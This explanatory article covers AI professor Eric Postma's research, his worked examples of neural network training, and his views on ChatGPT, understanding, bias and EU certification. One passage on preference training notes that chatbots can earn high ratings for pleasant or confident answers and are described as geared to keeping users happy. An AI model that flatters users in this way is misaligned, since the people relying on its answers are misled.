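# Eric Postma on what deep learning can and cannot do

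## Who Eric Postma is and how a neural network learns

Eric Postma is a Dutch professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at Tilburg University and the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science (JADS) in 's-Hertogenbosch. He argues that AI systems are very good at finding patterns but "utterly lack understanding of how this planet fits together", as he said in *Postma’s patterns*, a Tilburg University magazine interview from August 2020. He thinks humans are needed to work out how the planet fits together. He did not define understanding in the interview, but he seems to mean a grasp of how the parts of the world depend on one another, which is more than skill at any single task.

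Pattern recognition means finding regularities in data such as images or signals and using them to classify or predict new cases. Today it is usually done with a neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change as it trains on examples. Postma, who discusses the limits of these networks, has built them for most of his working life and has published on them since at least 1992.

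### From physics to neural networks

Postma first studied theoretical physics in Nijmegen. Einstein's book on relativity made him curious about perception, though he cared more about how people see in everyday life than about what an observer sees at extreme velocities. He switched to psychology, went on to cognitive science and took a minor in computer science. He told Tilburg University that the new cognitive science programme struck him as "a bit soft", and he needed mathematics and computing to follow the models that interested him, which were artificial neural networks inspired by biology. Researchers in Nijmegen preferred models built from IF-THEN rules, so Postma went to Leiden to do the neural network research for his master's thesis.

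Postma did his doctoral work on visual attention in Maastricht, under the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik. *Dynamic Gating in Vision* (Postma, van den Herik and Hudson, 1992) describes the task of attention as selecting the salient regions of a scene and remapping them into a form that does not depend on their position. Postma received his doctorate on 22 September 1994 for his thesis *SCAN* (Postma, 1994), which dealt with covert attention, or attending to something without turning the eyes towards it.

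A later journal article on the same model, also titled *SCAN*, describes how it is built from sparsely connected networks, which are a special case of the Ising lattice that physicists use to model magnets. Layers of these lattices act as gates that channel the selected part of the input to a fixed output window, so a pattern arrives in the same place wherever it started. Engineers still have to deal with patterns that appear in different positions, and many image networks now do so by applying the same weights at every position in the picture.

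Postma therefore came to neural networks as models of human seeing, and comparing people with machines has stayed at the centre of his research.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Eric Postma*, he followed van den Herik to Tilburg in 2008 to set up a research centre, the Tilburg Centre for Creative Computing. Van den Herik's valedictory lecture (2021), *De kracht van de blinde vlek* ("The Power of the Blind Spot"), confirms the year for his own appointment. Postma is now full professor at Tilburg. His university staff profile, *Eric Postma*, lists him under Computational Cognitive Science, while JADS's *Eric Postma* gives his department as Cognitive Science & AI. The JADS page also lists him as scientific director of a Responsible AI lab and, with Uzay Kaymak, of ILUSTRE, a project that applies AI to the energy and water transition in the Caribbean. He is a different person from Marie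 Šafář Postma, also a professor in Tilburg with a post at JADS, whom Baijens (2026) quotes in *De wetenschapper krijgt een nieuwe rol* on AI agents that do research.

The public record of his views is thin, and most of it comes from universities. After the 2020 interview, Roelofs (2023) introduced a recorded lecture for Tilburg graduates in *Behind the Tech of ChatGPT*. Two weeks later, in June 2023, Tilburg University's *AI is our core business; our university links people with technology* reported his views and a workshop he had given the Dutch House of Representatives that April. Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a free public lecture for 27 November 2024. Maastricht University's *Threats and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* announced another for "Monday 15 April", a date that fits both 2019 and 2024. Sources outside the universities include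 Innovation Origins' *AI is indispensable for generating efficient renewable energy*, an undated interview about energy in Curaçao, and PBS's *Art Authentication*, a page of answers to television viewers about forged paintings. Searches found no interviews or op-eds in NRC, de Volkskrant, NOS, Brabants Dagblad or Univers. The lecture announcements are mostly in the organisers' words, so the interviews are better evidence of his views.

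### Rules against examples

The rule-based AI that Nijmegen preferred starts from knowledge that people can state. A programmer who wants a computer to read a handwritten 7 might write: IF there is a horizontal stroke at the top AND a slanting stroke runs down from its right end, THEN the digit is a 7. The rule is easy to read and check. But when somebody writes a 7 with a bar through the middle or a curved top, the programmer has to add exceptions, and those exceptions need exceptions of their own.

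Explicit models do well when experts can name the factors that matter. One example is the work of Jaap de Wildt, another of van den Herik's doctoral students, who received his doctorate in 1993. He analysed 104 rulings by a Dutch appeal court on what counts as "suitable work" for an unemployed person and found seven factors that made a significant difference. Van den Herik reports that the knowledge system de Wildt built reached the same ruling as the court in 98 cases.

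Vision is harder, because people recognise things without knowing how they do it. Van den Herik had argued about this point at his doctoral defence in 1983. His supervisor, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, maintained that no computer would ever beat the human world chess champion, since that takes intuition and intuition cannot be programmed. Van den Herik replied that intuition is knowledge stored below awareness, and that one task of AI is to make it explicit. Fourteen years later IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. This disproved De Groot's prediction but did not settle his claim about intuition, because Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. A machine can evidently do the task without doing it the human way. Postma's claim about understanding also has one part about what machines can do and another about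 how they do it, and evidence against one need not count against the other.

Both men in that dispute assumed that somebody would have to spell the knowledge out, but a neural network learns it from examples. The programmer supplies pictures of digits labeled with the right answers and a procedure for reducing errors, and the regularities end up in the connection strengths. This makes the knowledge harder to read. An expert can read an IF-THEN rule and object to it, but can find very little to object to in a table of a million numbers.

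The two approaches can also be combined. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Postma, van den Herik and two colleagues used neural networks in 2002 to improve the order in which a chess program examines its moves. The program calculates with an explicit search procedure, alpha-beta, which skips lines of play that cannot change its decision. It can skip more of them when it examines good moves first.

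Postma regards deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, as the return of the networks of his student days under a new name. He is right about the mechanism. The units, the weights and the method of correcting them were all in use by the late 1980s. The field still lacked the mass of examples that the internet later supplied, the computing power to process them, and some technical changes that made many layers trainable. But an old mechanism at a vastly larger scale can do things that its first users never saw it do. Judging how much that matters for Postma's argument requires examining trained networks rather than their history.

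### One correction, worked through

Tilburg University reported that Postma explained ChatGPT to members of parliament "in intuitive rather than technical terms". The explanation below is the textbook one, with a little arithmetic. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Postma.

Take a single unit with two inputs, 1 and 0.5. They might be measurements from a picture, and the unit's job might be to say whether the picture shows a 7. Each input has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it counts. Let the weights start at 0.2 and 0.4. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

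0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

(Most networks add a trainable constant to this sum, left out here.) The unit then applies an activation function to the sum to produce its output. One such function, the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) for a sum z, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a sum of 0.4 it gives 0.60, which one can read as a 60% probability that the picture shows a 7.

The picture does show a 7, so the target is 1 and the output is too low. Training needs a measure of how bad the error is, called the loss. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a target of 1 is minus the natural logarithm of the output. Here the loss is 0.51. An output of 0.99 would have given a loss of only 0.01, while an output of 0.01 would have given 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

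Next comes the question of which way to move each weight. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to a weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. For a sigmoid unit with cross-entropy loss the slope is simple:

slope = (output − target) × input

The slope is −0.40 for the first weight and −0.20 for the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Training moves each weight in the opposite direction to its slope, by a fraction of the slope called the learning rate. Here the learning rate is 0.5, so the first weight rises by 0.20 and the second by 0.10.

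| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second weight | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Output | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The first weight moved twice as far because its input was twice as large and so contributed more to the error. Repeating the step on the same picture raises the output to 0.70 and then 0.74, by less each time, because the correction shrinks along with the error. If the picture had shown some other digit, with a target of 0, the same formula would have lowered the weights to about −0.10 and 0.25, and the output to 0.51.

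### Many layers, many examples

A single unit can only draw a straight boundary between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects, and many simple problems have no such boundary. For example, no choice of weights lets a single unit output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" when both or neither are. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the final unit solves this problem, because the final unit then works on combinations of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. In image networks, early layers typically come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to textures, shapes and parts of objects. Without the activation function, a stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, no more capable than a single layer.

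Layers complicate the correction because the training data, the examples from which the network learns, give a target only for the final output and not for the units in the middle. The standard solution, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the connections. Suppose the 0.5 in the example was the output of an earlier sigmoid unit. That unit's share of the error is the final error (−0.40) times the weight that connects the two units (0.4) times the slope of the earlier unit's sigmoid at that point (0.25), which makes −0.04. A weight in the earlier unit with an input of 1 would therefore rise by 0.02, a tenth of the change in the later unit's first weight.

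That shrinkage was one of the obstacles to deep networks. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so unless large weights compensate, ten sigmoid layers can cut the error signal to about a millionth, and the earliest layers then hardly learn. A simpler activation function passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive sums, so the error signal shrinks much less.

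Training repeats this procedure on small batches of data, adjusting every weight a little each time, often for millions of steps. Developers hold back some examples and test the network on those, because a network with enough weights can memorise its training data and still fail on anything new. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learns the same way from text. Its target is the next piece of text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that followed. Developers then usually train it further on other signals, such as people's ratings of its answers.

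The procedure lowers an error on examples and does not refer to planets, digits or illnesses, which fits Postma's description of these systems as finders of patterns. His further claim, that they lack understanding, does not follow from the procedure alone. A network might reduce its error by storing surface regularities that happen to hold in the training data. It might also form a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works, which supports predictions in new situations. Held-out examples from the same source may not distinguish the two, so researchers have to test the network on situations unlike its training data or look inside it.

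## His examples of pattern recognition that works and fails

Postma mostly explains pattern recognition through projects he has worked on. In the 2020 interview with Tilburg University, he talked about Van Gogh's brushwork, planets around other stars and malnourished children. His example of failure, toothbrushes that object-recognition systems miss, seems to come from other people's research. The inputs have little in common, but the results depend heavily on which examples people chose for training.

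### Van Gogh's brushwork

On a visit to the Van Gogh Museum, Postma noticed that the experts spoke of the "rhythm" of the painter's brushwork but could not really say what it was. He wanted an algorithm that would recognise the pattern in the texture of the paint. Early programs of this kind measured features that researchers picked in advance, such as edges. Later ones use a neural network to select the features.

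Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023) used the second approach in *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*. The study is an example of Postma's research, not of the best that image networks can do in 2026. They collected images of 654 paintings that a standard catalogue lists as Van Goghs, leaving out any that experts now doubt. The contrast set, which the network should reject, held 600 works by painters with a related style, such as Cézanne and Toulouse-Lautrec, and 69 copies, imitations and forgeries.

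The procedure cuts each image into up to 16 tiles, plus a square from the centre, so that the input includes both brushstrokes and composition. The network gives each piece a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means Van Gogh, and the average score determines how the whole painting is classified. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times, each time randomly dividing the paintings into training and test sets. They kept all pieces of a painting in the same set, because otherwise the network could score well by recognising a canvas it had partly seen in training.

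The best network, EfficientNetB5, classified 92.5% of the test paintings correctly. Most of that success came from separating Van Gogh from his contemporaries. It classified only 53% of the imitations correctly, even though each imitation had counted ten times as heavily in training as a work by a contemporary. So the researchers dropped the contemporaries, searched auction records for more imitations, and retrained two of the networks on a contrast set of 137 imitations.

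| Network | Contrast set | Correct on Van Goghs | Correct on imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB5 | Mostly contemporaries | 95% | 53% |
| Swin-Tiny | Mostly contemporaries | 91% | 53% |
| EfficientNetB5 | Imitations only | 96% | 73% |
| Swin-Tiny | Imitations only | 88% | 84% |

Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer, an image network that uses the same attention mechanism as large language models. Its overall accuracy on the new set was 86%, lower than the 92.5% from the first experiment, but the task was much closer to real authentication. The jump from 53% to 84% calls for some caution because the test imitations changed along with the training imitations, and some of the auction pieces may be easier to tell from a Van Gogh. The first tests also contained only about seven imitations each, so their scores varied widely between runs.

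Suppose that owners submit 100 paintings and that 10 are real Van Goghs. With such a score, Swin-Tiny would accept about 9 of the real ones but also about 14 of the 90 imitations, so a buyer who relied on a verdict of "Van Gogh" would be wrong more often than right. A human expert can also use the painting's ownership history and laboratory tests, while the network gets only a digital image, which varies with the camera and the lighting. Postma also didn't get his definition of rhythm. The network responds to something in the pictures, but it outputs a probability, not a description that the museum's experts could use.

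*Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study that Postma co-authored, shows even more clearly how much depends on the training data. The researchers trained a larger Swin network without any human forgeries, and it detected 27% of the works they tested by the forgers Otto Wacker and John Myatt. When they added 30 fake Van Goghs made with the image generator Stable Diffusion to the training data, the figure rose to 66%. The network detected about 1% of Stable Diffusion's own fakes without such images in training and 96% with them. The figures for human forgeries are rough because the collection held only 19 of them, but the difference for Stable Diffusion's fakes is far too large to be due to chance.

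Image generators can also overdo a pattern. *Starry Night* is famous for its swirling sky, and *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) shows Stable Diffusion's recreations of other Van Gogh paintings with the same swirls, which the originals lack.

### Planets around other stars

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. If it passes between its star and the Earth, it blocks a little of the starlight. The fraction it blocks is the area of the planet's disc divided by the area of the star's disc, which is the square of the ratio of their radii:

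dip = (planet's radius / star's radius)²

Jupiter's radius is about a tenth of the Sun's, so a distant observer would see the Sun dim by about 1% while Jupiter crossed it. Earth's radius is about 0.0092 of the Sun's, so it would dim the Sun by only 0.008%.

Postma said that people are good at perceiving such dips, and that he, Koko Visser and Bas Bosma were trying to establish whether AI can identify them too. NASA's Kepler telescope measured the brightness of each star about every 30 minutes for about four years, producing about 70,000 measurements per star. An ordinary search program first makes the network's task much easier. It looks for a dip that repeats at regular intervals, then "folds" the record by cutting it into stretches one orbit long and laying them on top of each other. The dip stays in the same place while the random noise partly cancels out. If the noise is independent from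 one crossing to the next, averaging 100 crossings cuts it to a tenth, while averaging four cuts it only to half. A planet with a year-long orbit would have crossed its star only about four times while Kepler watched, so small planets on wide orbits are especially hard to find.

In *A one-armed CNN for exoplanet detection from light curves*, Visser, Bosma and Postma (2021) used a network called Genesis to classify folded light curves as planet candidates or as something else, such as noise. The curves came from a set of 15,737, and each consisted of 2,001 numbers. Astronomers still have to confirm the candidates with further observations. Genesis was a deliberately small version of an earlier network, Astronet, with about 389,000 adjustable numbers instead of more than 8.7 million. It classified 95.5% of the test curves correctly, compared with 96.0% for Astronet.

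Genesis did clearly worse than Astronet on another measure, the probability that a randomly chosen candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-candidate. Genesis reached 94.5% and Astronet 98.8%. Visser and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that they tuned Genesis for accuracy, whereas Astronet's developers tuned for this probability. The gap could matter to astronomers with limited telescope time, because they need the most promising candidates at the top of the list.

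The researchers also found that the usual division into training and test data slightly overstated the network's performance; the estimate fell by almost 0.7 percentage points when they used many random divisions. A bigger worry is that a network trained on Kepler data may not work on data from other surveys, such as that of NASA's later satellite TESS. Visser and colleagues argue that a smaller network may transfer better because it is less prone to memorising quirks of its training data. That is plausible, but they tested Genesis only on Kepler data.

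Newer networks may need less data preparation. *Luminis Stellarum et Machina* (2025), a review of machine learning on such brightness records, lists a 2025 transformer that identifies crossings without folding the data or assuming that the crossings repeat.

### Malnourished children

Postma has also worked with Hezha Mohammedkhan, Hein Fleuren and the aid organisation Welthungerhilfe on detecting malnutrition in children. The system uses a few photographs to produce a warning, ideally early enough for somebody to help. The publication list *Eric O. Postma* includes a 2023 conference paper titled *Image-Based Body Shape Estimation to Detect Malnutrition*, so the relevant pattern is body shape. Children's build differs between populations, so a network trained mainly on one group could misjudge another. Privacy, which Postma said calls for "creative solutions", makes it harder to collect the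 varied photographs that would reduce this risk.

### Toothbrushes from rich and poor countries

According to the 2020 interview, object-recognition systems from Google, Facebook and other companies expertly recognise toothbrushes from rich countries but "altogether fail" to recognise those from poor ones. Postma called this a bias, a systematic error that favours some groups or cases. The interview does not cite a study, but the most likely source is a paper by four Facebook researchers that uses toothbrushes as an example.

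*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one network trained on public data, on photographs of household items. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's income. A system was counted as correct if human annotators judged that any of its first five answers matched the object. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500. It was about 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States.

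The example is right about the direction of the error, but "altogether fail" overstates its size, since these gaps are serious but far from total failure. DeVries and colleagues give no separate figure for toothbrushes, and none of the six systems was Facebook's own.

The photographs suggest two reasons for the errors. Some objects look different, such as a bar of soap in a Nepalese home that all six systems mistook for food. Others appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. If most toothbrushes in the training images are beside washbasins, a network can lower its training error by using the washbasin as a clue, but that clue is missing in homes without washbasins.

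Postma blamed the training, not the AI systems. The evidence largely supports him. DeVries and colleagues mapped three widely used image collections and found far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. The collectors had also searched mostly in English, and searching for "wedding" in English brings up different pictures than searching for it in Hindi. But the researchers doubted that better sampling would be enough. They thought a full solution would probably need training algorithms that can learn a new kind of object from a few examples and depend less on how often things appear in the data. That is a weakness of the learning method, so the problem lies partly in the systems too.

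Some of the trouble also comes from the labels. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that about 38% of the images in a larger version of Dollar Street did not match their label well. One photograph from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal. Elsewhere people clean their teeth with a chewing stick, and a system that doesn't call it a toothbrush is arguably not wrong.

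Nwatu and colleagues therefore described objects by what they are for. Instead of asking CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, for a "bed", they asked for an object that provides a place to sleep. This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points in SigLIP 2, a model from 2025. They had not retrained either network, so part of the gap came from the wording of the question. However, CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall. When asked for something that cleans dishes, for instance, it returned dishes and cutlery. Combining the name with the function worked better, with large gains for poorer homes and slight losses for richer ones.

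The gap has persisted as networks have improved. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how image models will perform on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street images. Better models scored higher for every income group, but they gained more percentage points on the richer homes. The gap may be smaller in the newest general-purpose assistants, which also accept pictures, but neither this test nor the work on CLIP and SigLIP 2 measures it there.

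### A certification authority

By 2020, Postma had for some time been calling for a central authority, national or European, to certify AI systems, and he wanted "democratic and independent checks" on companies such as Google. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act includes a form of certification called conformity assessment, in which someone, often the company that made the system, has to establish that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

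The table combines the procedures in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the starting dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. Harmonised standards are official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | From |
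|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or rating credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | Whoever that law prescribes, in some cases a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

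The Commission's online text of Article 43 does not yet include this summer's amendments, so some details may have changed. *Annex VI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the procedure for the middle row, "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system and documents. The law comes closest to Postma's independent authority when police, immigration or asylum services will use a biometric system. If such a system needs outside assessment, a public supervisor assesses it instead of a notified body that the provider has chosen.

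Ordinary object recognition is not among the high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A photo app that misses toothbrushes in Burkina Faso would therefore need no conformity assessment, and neither would a program that judges Van Goghs or sorts light curves. The malnutrition detector might need one if its makers sold it as a medical device. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do, which is a reasonable way to use scarce inspectors, but it leaves out the case Postma used to argue for certification.

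Even the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay was partly due to missing standards: the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

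The standards also matter for Postma's demand for democratic checks. A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law, so whoever writes them has a large say in what the law means in practice. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

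An authority of the kind Postma wants could test for the toothbrush problem fairly easily by measuring accuracy separately for each income group, as DeVries and colleagues did. Deciding how large a gap should make a product lose its certificate would be harder. No network will score exactly the same for every group, and Postma did not say in the interview how large a gap he would accept.

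## What he has said about understanding, ChatGPT and risk

In the 2020 interview in which he called for a certification authority, Postma told Tilburg University that prophecies of robots ruling the world in thirty years are "sheer nonsense". He then said that AI systems detect patterns very well but "utterly lack understanding" of how the planet fits together.

He spoke to a university magazine in August 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, and more than two years before ChatGPT. He discussed AI systems that find things in images and signals. Language models and chatbots did not come up in the interview.

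Postma may have meant the phrase about the planet more literally than it sounds. He had just described projects on biodiversity, deforestation and plastic in rivers, and had said he hoped that new money for AI would go mainly towards preventing a climate catastrophe. A network can find a cleared patch of forest in a satellite image, but working out why somebody cleared it, and what would happen to the river and the village downstream if they stopped, takes knowledge of how natural and social causes are connected. He probably had this kind of understanding in mind, which is a demanding standard because few people have much of it either.

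The remark about robots is also fairly narrow. It concerns one kind of disaster, around 2050, and doesn't cover the harms from biased systems that made him ask for outside checks. Postma said that robots will not rule the world and, in the next sentence, that AI lacks understanding. A reader naturally takes the second statement as the reason for the first, but he did not say it was. That reasoning also assumes that a machine would have to understand how the world fits together before it could gain power over people, and Postma did not argue for this.

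### The parliamentary briefing of April 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within two months, Ephraim, a Dutch member of parliament, asked the government in written questions whether it agreed that pupils who use the program fail to learn writing skills they will need later in life (Ephraim, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Ephraim (Groep Van Haga)*).

The House of Representatives invited Postma to explain ChatGPT at a one-hour public briefing on 19 April 2023. *Masterclass ChatGPT* (2023), a notice from the House's standing committee on digital affairs (vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken), lists three speakers. Postma was to explain how ChatGPT works and place it in the wider development of AI. Arjan Goudsblom of TechLeap.nl would cover uses in business, especially start-ups, and José van Dijck, a professor of media and digital society in Utrecht, would cover the consequences for society,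 with a focus on education and the media. This is very probably the "workshop" Postma later described, since the month, audience and subject match.

Postma had perhaps twenty minutes, and someone else was covering the social consequences. So if he said little about danger that afternoon, we could infer very little from that about his views on risk.

Postma gave his own account in an interview with Tilburg University two months later. He said one member of parliament had told him that ChatGPT was almost like magic. He could understand the reaction because "the technology has aspects that we don't yet fully understand", but he was keen to get across the "sober message" that it isn't magic. He thinks that sharing knowledge takes away the mystique, and that politicians should be critical of such innovations.

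### How a language model produces text

The interview does not repeat the explanation he gave the politicians. The standard one goes as follows, with invented numbers.

A language model works with pieces of text, which may be whole words or parts of words. Given the text "The planet passes in front of its", the network turns each piece into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through many layers. In these layers, an operation called attention adds information from earlier pieces to each piece's list, so the list for "its" can reflect that the sentence is about a planet. Postma's doctoral model of vision also dealt with attention, but it selected one region of a scene, while a language model blends information from many pieces at once. At the end, the network gives a score to every piece in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more.

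Take just three candidates, "star", "sun" and "moon", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability = e^score / (sum of e^score over all candidates)

| Next word | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| star | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| sun | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| moon | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

Each extra point of score makes a word about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as scores of 3, 2 and 1.

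The program then picks a word. It could always take the most probable one, but chatbots usually draw at random according to the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Developers can make the draw more or less random by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "star" to 87%, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 51%.

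The program adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text. If it picked "star" and then gave a full stop a probability of 50%, the chance of that exact ending was 0.67 × 0.5, or about 33%. The program normally does not erase a word. After an unlucky draw of "moon", it scores the next words as part of a sentence about a moon and may continue fluently from the mistake, although it can also write a correction.

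Training applies the correction rule for a single unit to every candidate word at once. If the next word in the training text was "sun", its target is 1 and the target for the others is 0. Subtracting the target from the probability gives slopes of 0.67 for "star", −0.76 for "sun" and 0.09 for "moon", so training raises the score for "sun" and lowers the other two, "star" more than "moon". But "star" was also a good word. Over many similar sentences, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving each word the probability with which it actually follows in such texts.

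That target is about text, so it covers truth only as far as the texts are true. *ChatGPT workshop voor docenten* (Wiersma and Dawitz, 2023) summarises how Jelle Zuidema, a language technology researcher, explained this to teachers at the University of Amsterdam in January 2023. He said that ChatGPT produces plausible continuations, and that its training covered grammar and genres but its content was often incorrect because nobody had optimised the model for truthfulness. "Often incorrect" was a fair description of the first ChatGPT but is too harsh for the models of 2026, although they still make things up.

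A network trained only to continue text might respond to an exam question with another exam question, because that is what tends to follow in exam papers. To turn it into a chatbot, developers continue the training on example conversations in which questions get answers. Then they ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the first network to produce answers that the second rates highly. Zuidema's description of ChatGPT as a program geared to keeping its users happy fits this stage well. An answer can get a high rating for being pleasant or confident, and the people who compare answers cannot always check them. Developers also train more recent models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones.

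Postma's reply to the member of parliament makes good sense given this background. The procedure involves no magic, since every step is arithmetic that a programmer wrote down. But people cannot yet fully explain why billions of trained weights give "star" a 2 and "moon" a 0.

His concession does not contradict his 2020 remark, which was about AI in general at a time when his examples were image networks. It is slightly at odds with the word "utterly" in that remark, though, because people who do not fully know what a network has learned can hardly be sure that it understands nothing.

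### Misconceptions on both sides

The university published the recorded lecture for Tilburg graduates on 31 May 2023. According to Roelofs, Postma thinks people often worry about AI because they misunderstand what it can do now and will be able to do later. He traced these misconceptions to scholars without a technical background, who do not fully understand how AI works, and to scholars with one, who do not fully understand how complex people and societies are.

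The wording of this diagnosis is mostly Roelofs's, but the idea is clearly Postma's. In 2020 he told Tilburg University that it was "unfortunate" that most policymakers and politicians have no technical background, and that society needs people who understand both the human and the technical side. He added that Tilburg's degree programmes train such people, so the diagnosis also promotes his department, but that doesn't make it wrong. Knowing how to compute every probability in the table above doesn't tell an engineer what pupils will do with a machine that writes essays.

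How dangerous AI becomes depends on what the systems can do and on how people, companies and governments respond to them. If technical scholars tend to misjudge that response, their reassurances, including Postma's own forecast, deserve the same scrutiny as other people's alarm. Postma is better placed than most because he studied both physics and psychology, but "sheer nonsense" is still a confident verdict on a question that, by his own account, takes two kinds of expertise.

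The lecture was to give a "gentle technical explanation" of systems such as ChatGPT and to compare artificial with human intelligence. Roelofs's introduction does not list the differences Postma saw. It describes ChatGPT as having an "amazing ability to understand and answer complex questions", but this is the announcement's wording and can't be attributed to Postma. "Understand" there means little more than responding sensibly to what somebody typed.

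### A PR stunt and a tsunami

Postma's fullest statement about ChatGPT is the interview of 12 June 2023 in *ChatGPT*, a set of Tilburg University pages about its approach to the new tools. Much of the interview promotes the university. Postma says that a product like ChatGPT did not surprise Tilburg, where more than 80 researchers in his department were working on the computer science, neuroscience, linguistics and philosophy behind language models.

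Postma told Tilburg University that "ChatGPT is a PR stunt," meaning that OpenAI had released it to make this form of AI better known and more widely applicable. He said the underlying technology was "not all that new" and researchers had been using it for years.

The second half of that is easy to support. In Tilburg University's *Alignment of Algorithms*, an undated article from before ChatGPT, his colleague Marie Postma says that the department had already worked for several years with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, while industry was hardly using them. Training on people's preferences was not new in November 2022 either. Still, using a chatbot that answers questions is very different from using a model that continues text, and the later stages of training turned the model into the chatbot. Describing only the underlying technology leaves out much of what surprised people.

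The phrase "PR stunt" is harder to defend. Emiel Krahmer, a language researcher at Tilburg, gave a more commercial explanation in *The impact of a new 'writing robot'*, an interview in the university's news magazine, Univers. He called ChatGPT a commercial product that was free for the time being and might go behind a paywall once everyone was using it. OpenAI kept a free version but started selling a subscription in February 2023, so the publicity was already bringing in customers by the time Postma spoke. Krahmer also pointed out that outsiders did not know exactly how the model was built or what data it was trained on. This differs from the ignorance Postma conceded to the member of parliament, because OpenAI could publish those details, but publishing the weights would not by itself explain what the network had learned.

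In the same interview, Postma compared the arrival of AI to a tsunami. He said people who know one is coming are better off "riding the swell" than standing on the beach. He thought the technology was fairly old but that its effects on society would be very large. He said dealing with ChatGPT and other forms of AI is a challenge for every discipline, but he was also enthusiastic about uses such as optimising the energy market and lightening the burden on medical care.

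Learning to use the technology early is sensible advice for a student or a company. The tsunami comparison is less helpful as a description of the politics, because companies decide what to release and parliaments decide what to allow, whereas nobody decides how high a tsunami will be. Postma evidently knows this, since he wanted a certification authority. That authority does not come up in the interview, but his request that politicians take a critical attitude is consistent with it.

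### Later lectures and a second-hand quotation

Maastricht University announced his public lecture on threats and opportunities for Monday 15 April. The year is much more likely to be 2024 than 2019, the other recent year when that date fell on a Monday, because the page's picture has a file path from March 2023. He was to outline the history of AI, explain how deep learning emerged, demonstrate some applications, discuss limitations and threats, and end with ways AI could make the world a better place. The announcement names no particular threat. He was also due to give a public lecture in Eindhoven that November.

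In Platforms vmbo's *Introductie tot AI & ChatGPT*, the slides of a March 2025 workshop for teachers in pre-vocational secondary education, one slide appears to credit Postma with saying that AI is here to stay, keeps evolving and "zet het onderwijs nog verder op zijn kop" (turns education even further upside down). Students from Eindhoven University of Technology made the slides. The quotation has no date or source and appears beside unsourced headlines, such as one about AI detecting Alzheimer's disease with 99% certainty. Searches did not find the original. The remark would be consistent with his earlier talk of a tsunami, but it is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the upheaval would be good or bad for pupils.

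Searches also found no first-hand statement by him on language models or risk from 2025 or 2026, though he may well have made some. As of August 2026, his JADS profile mentions neither subject. It describes tasks on which people and AI "compete", such as medical diagnosis and attributing works of art, whereas the 2020 interview stressed how they complement each other. That one word is weak evidence of a change in his view.

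### What changed between 2020 and 2024

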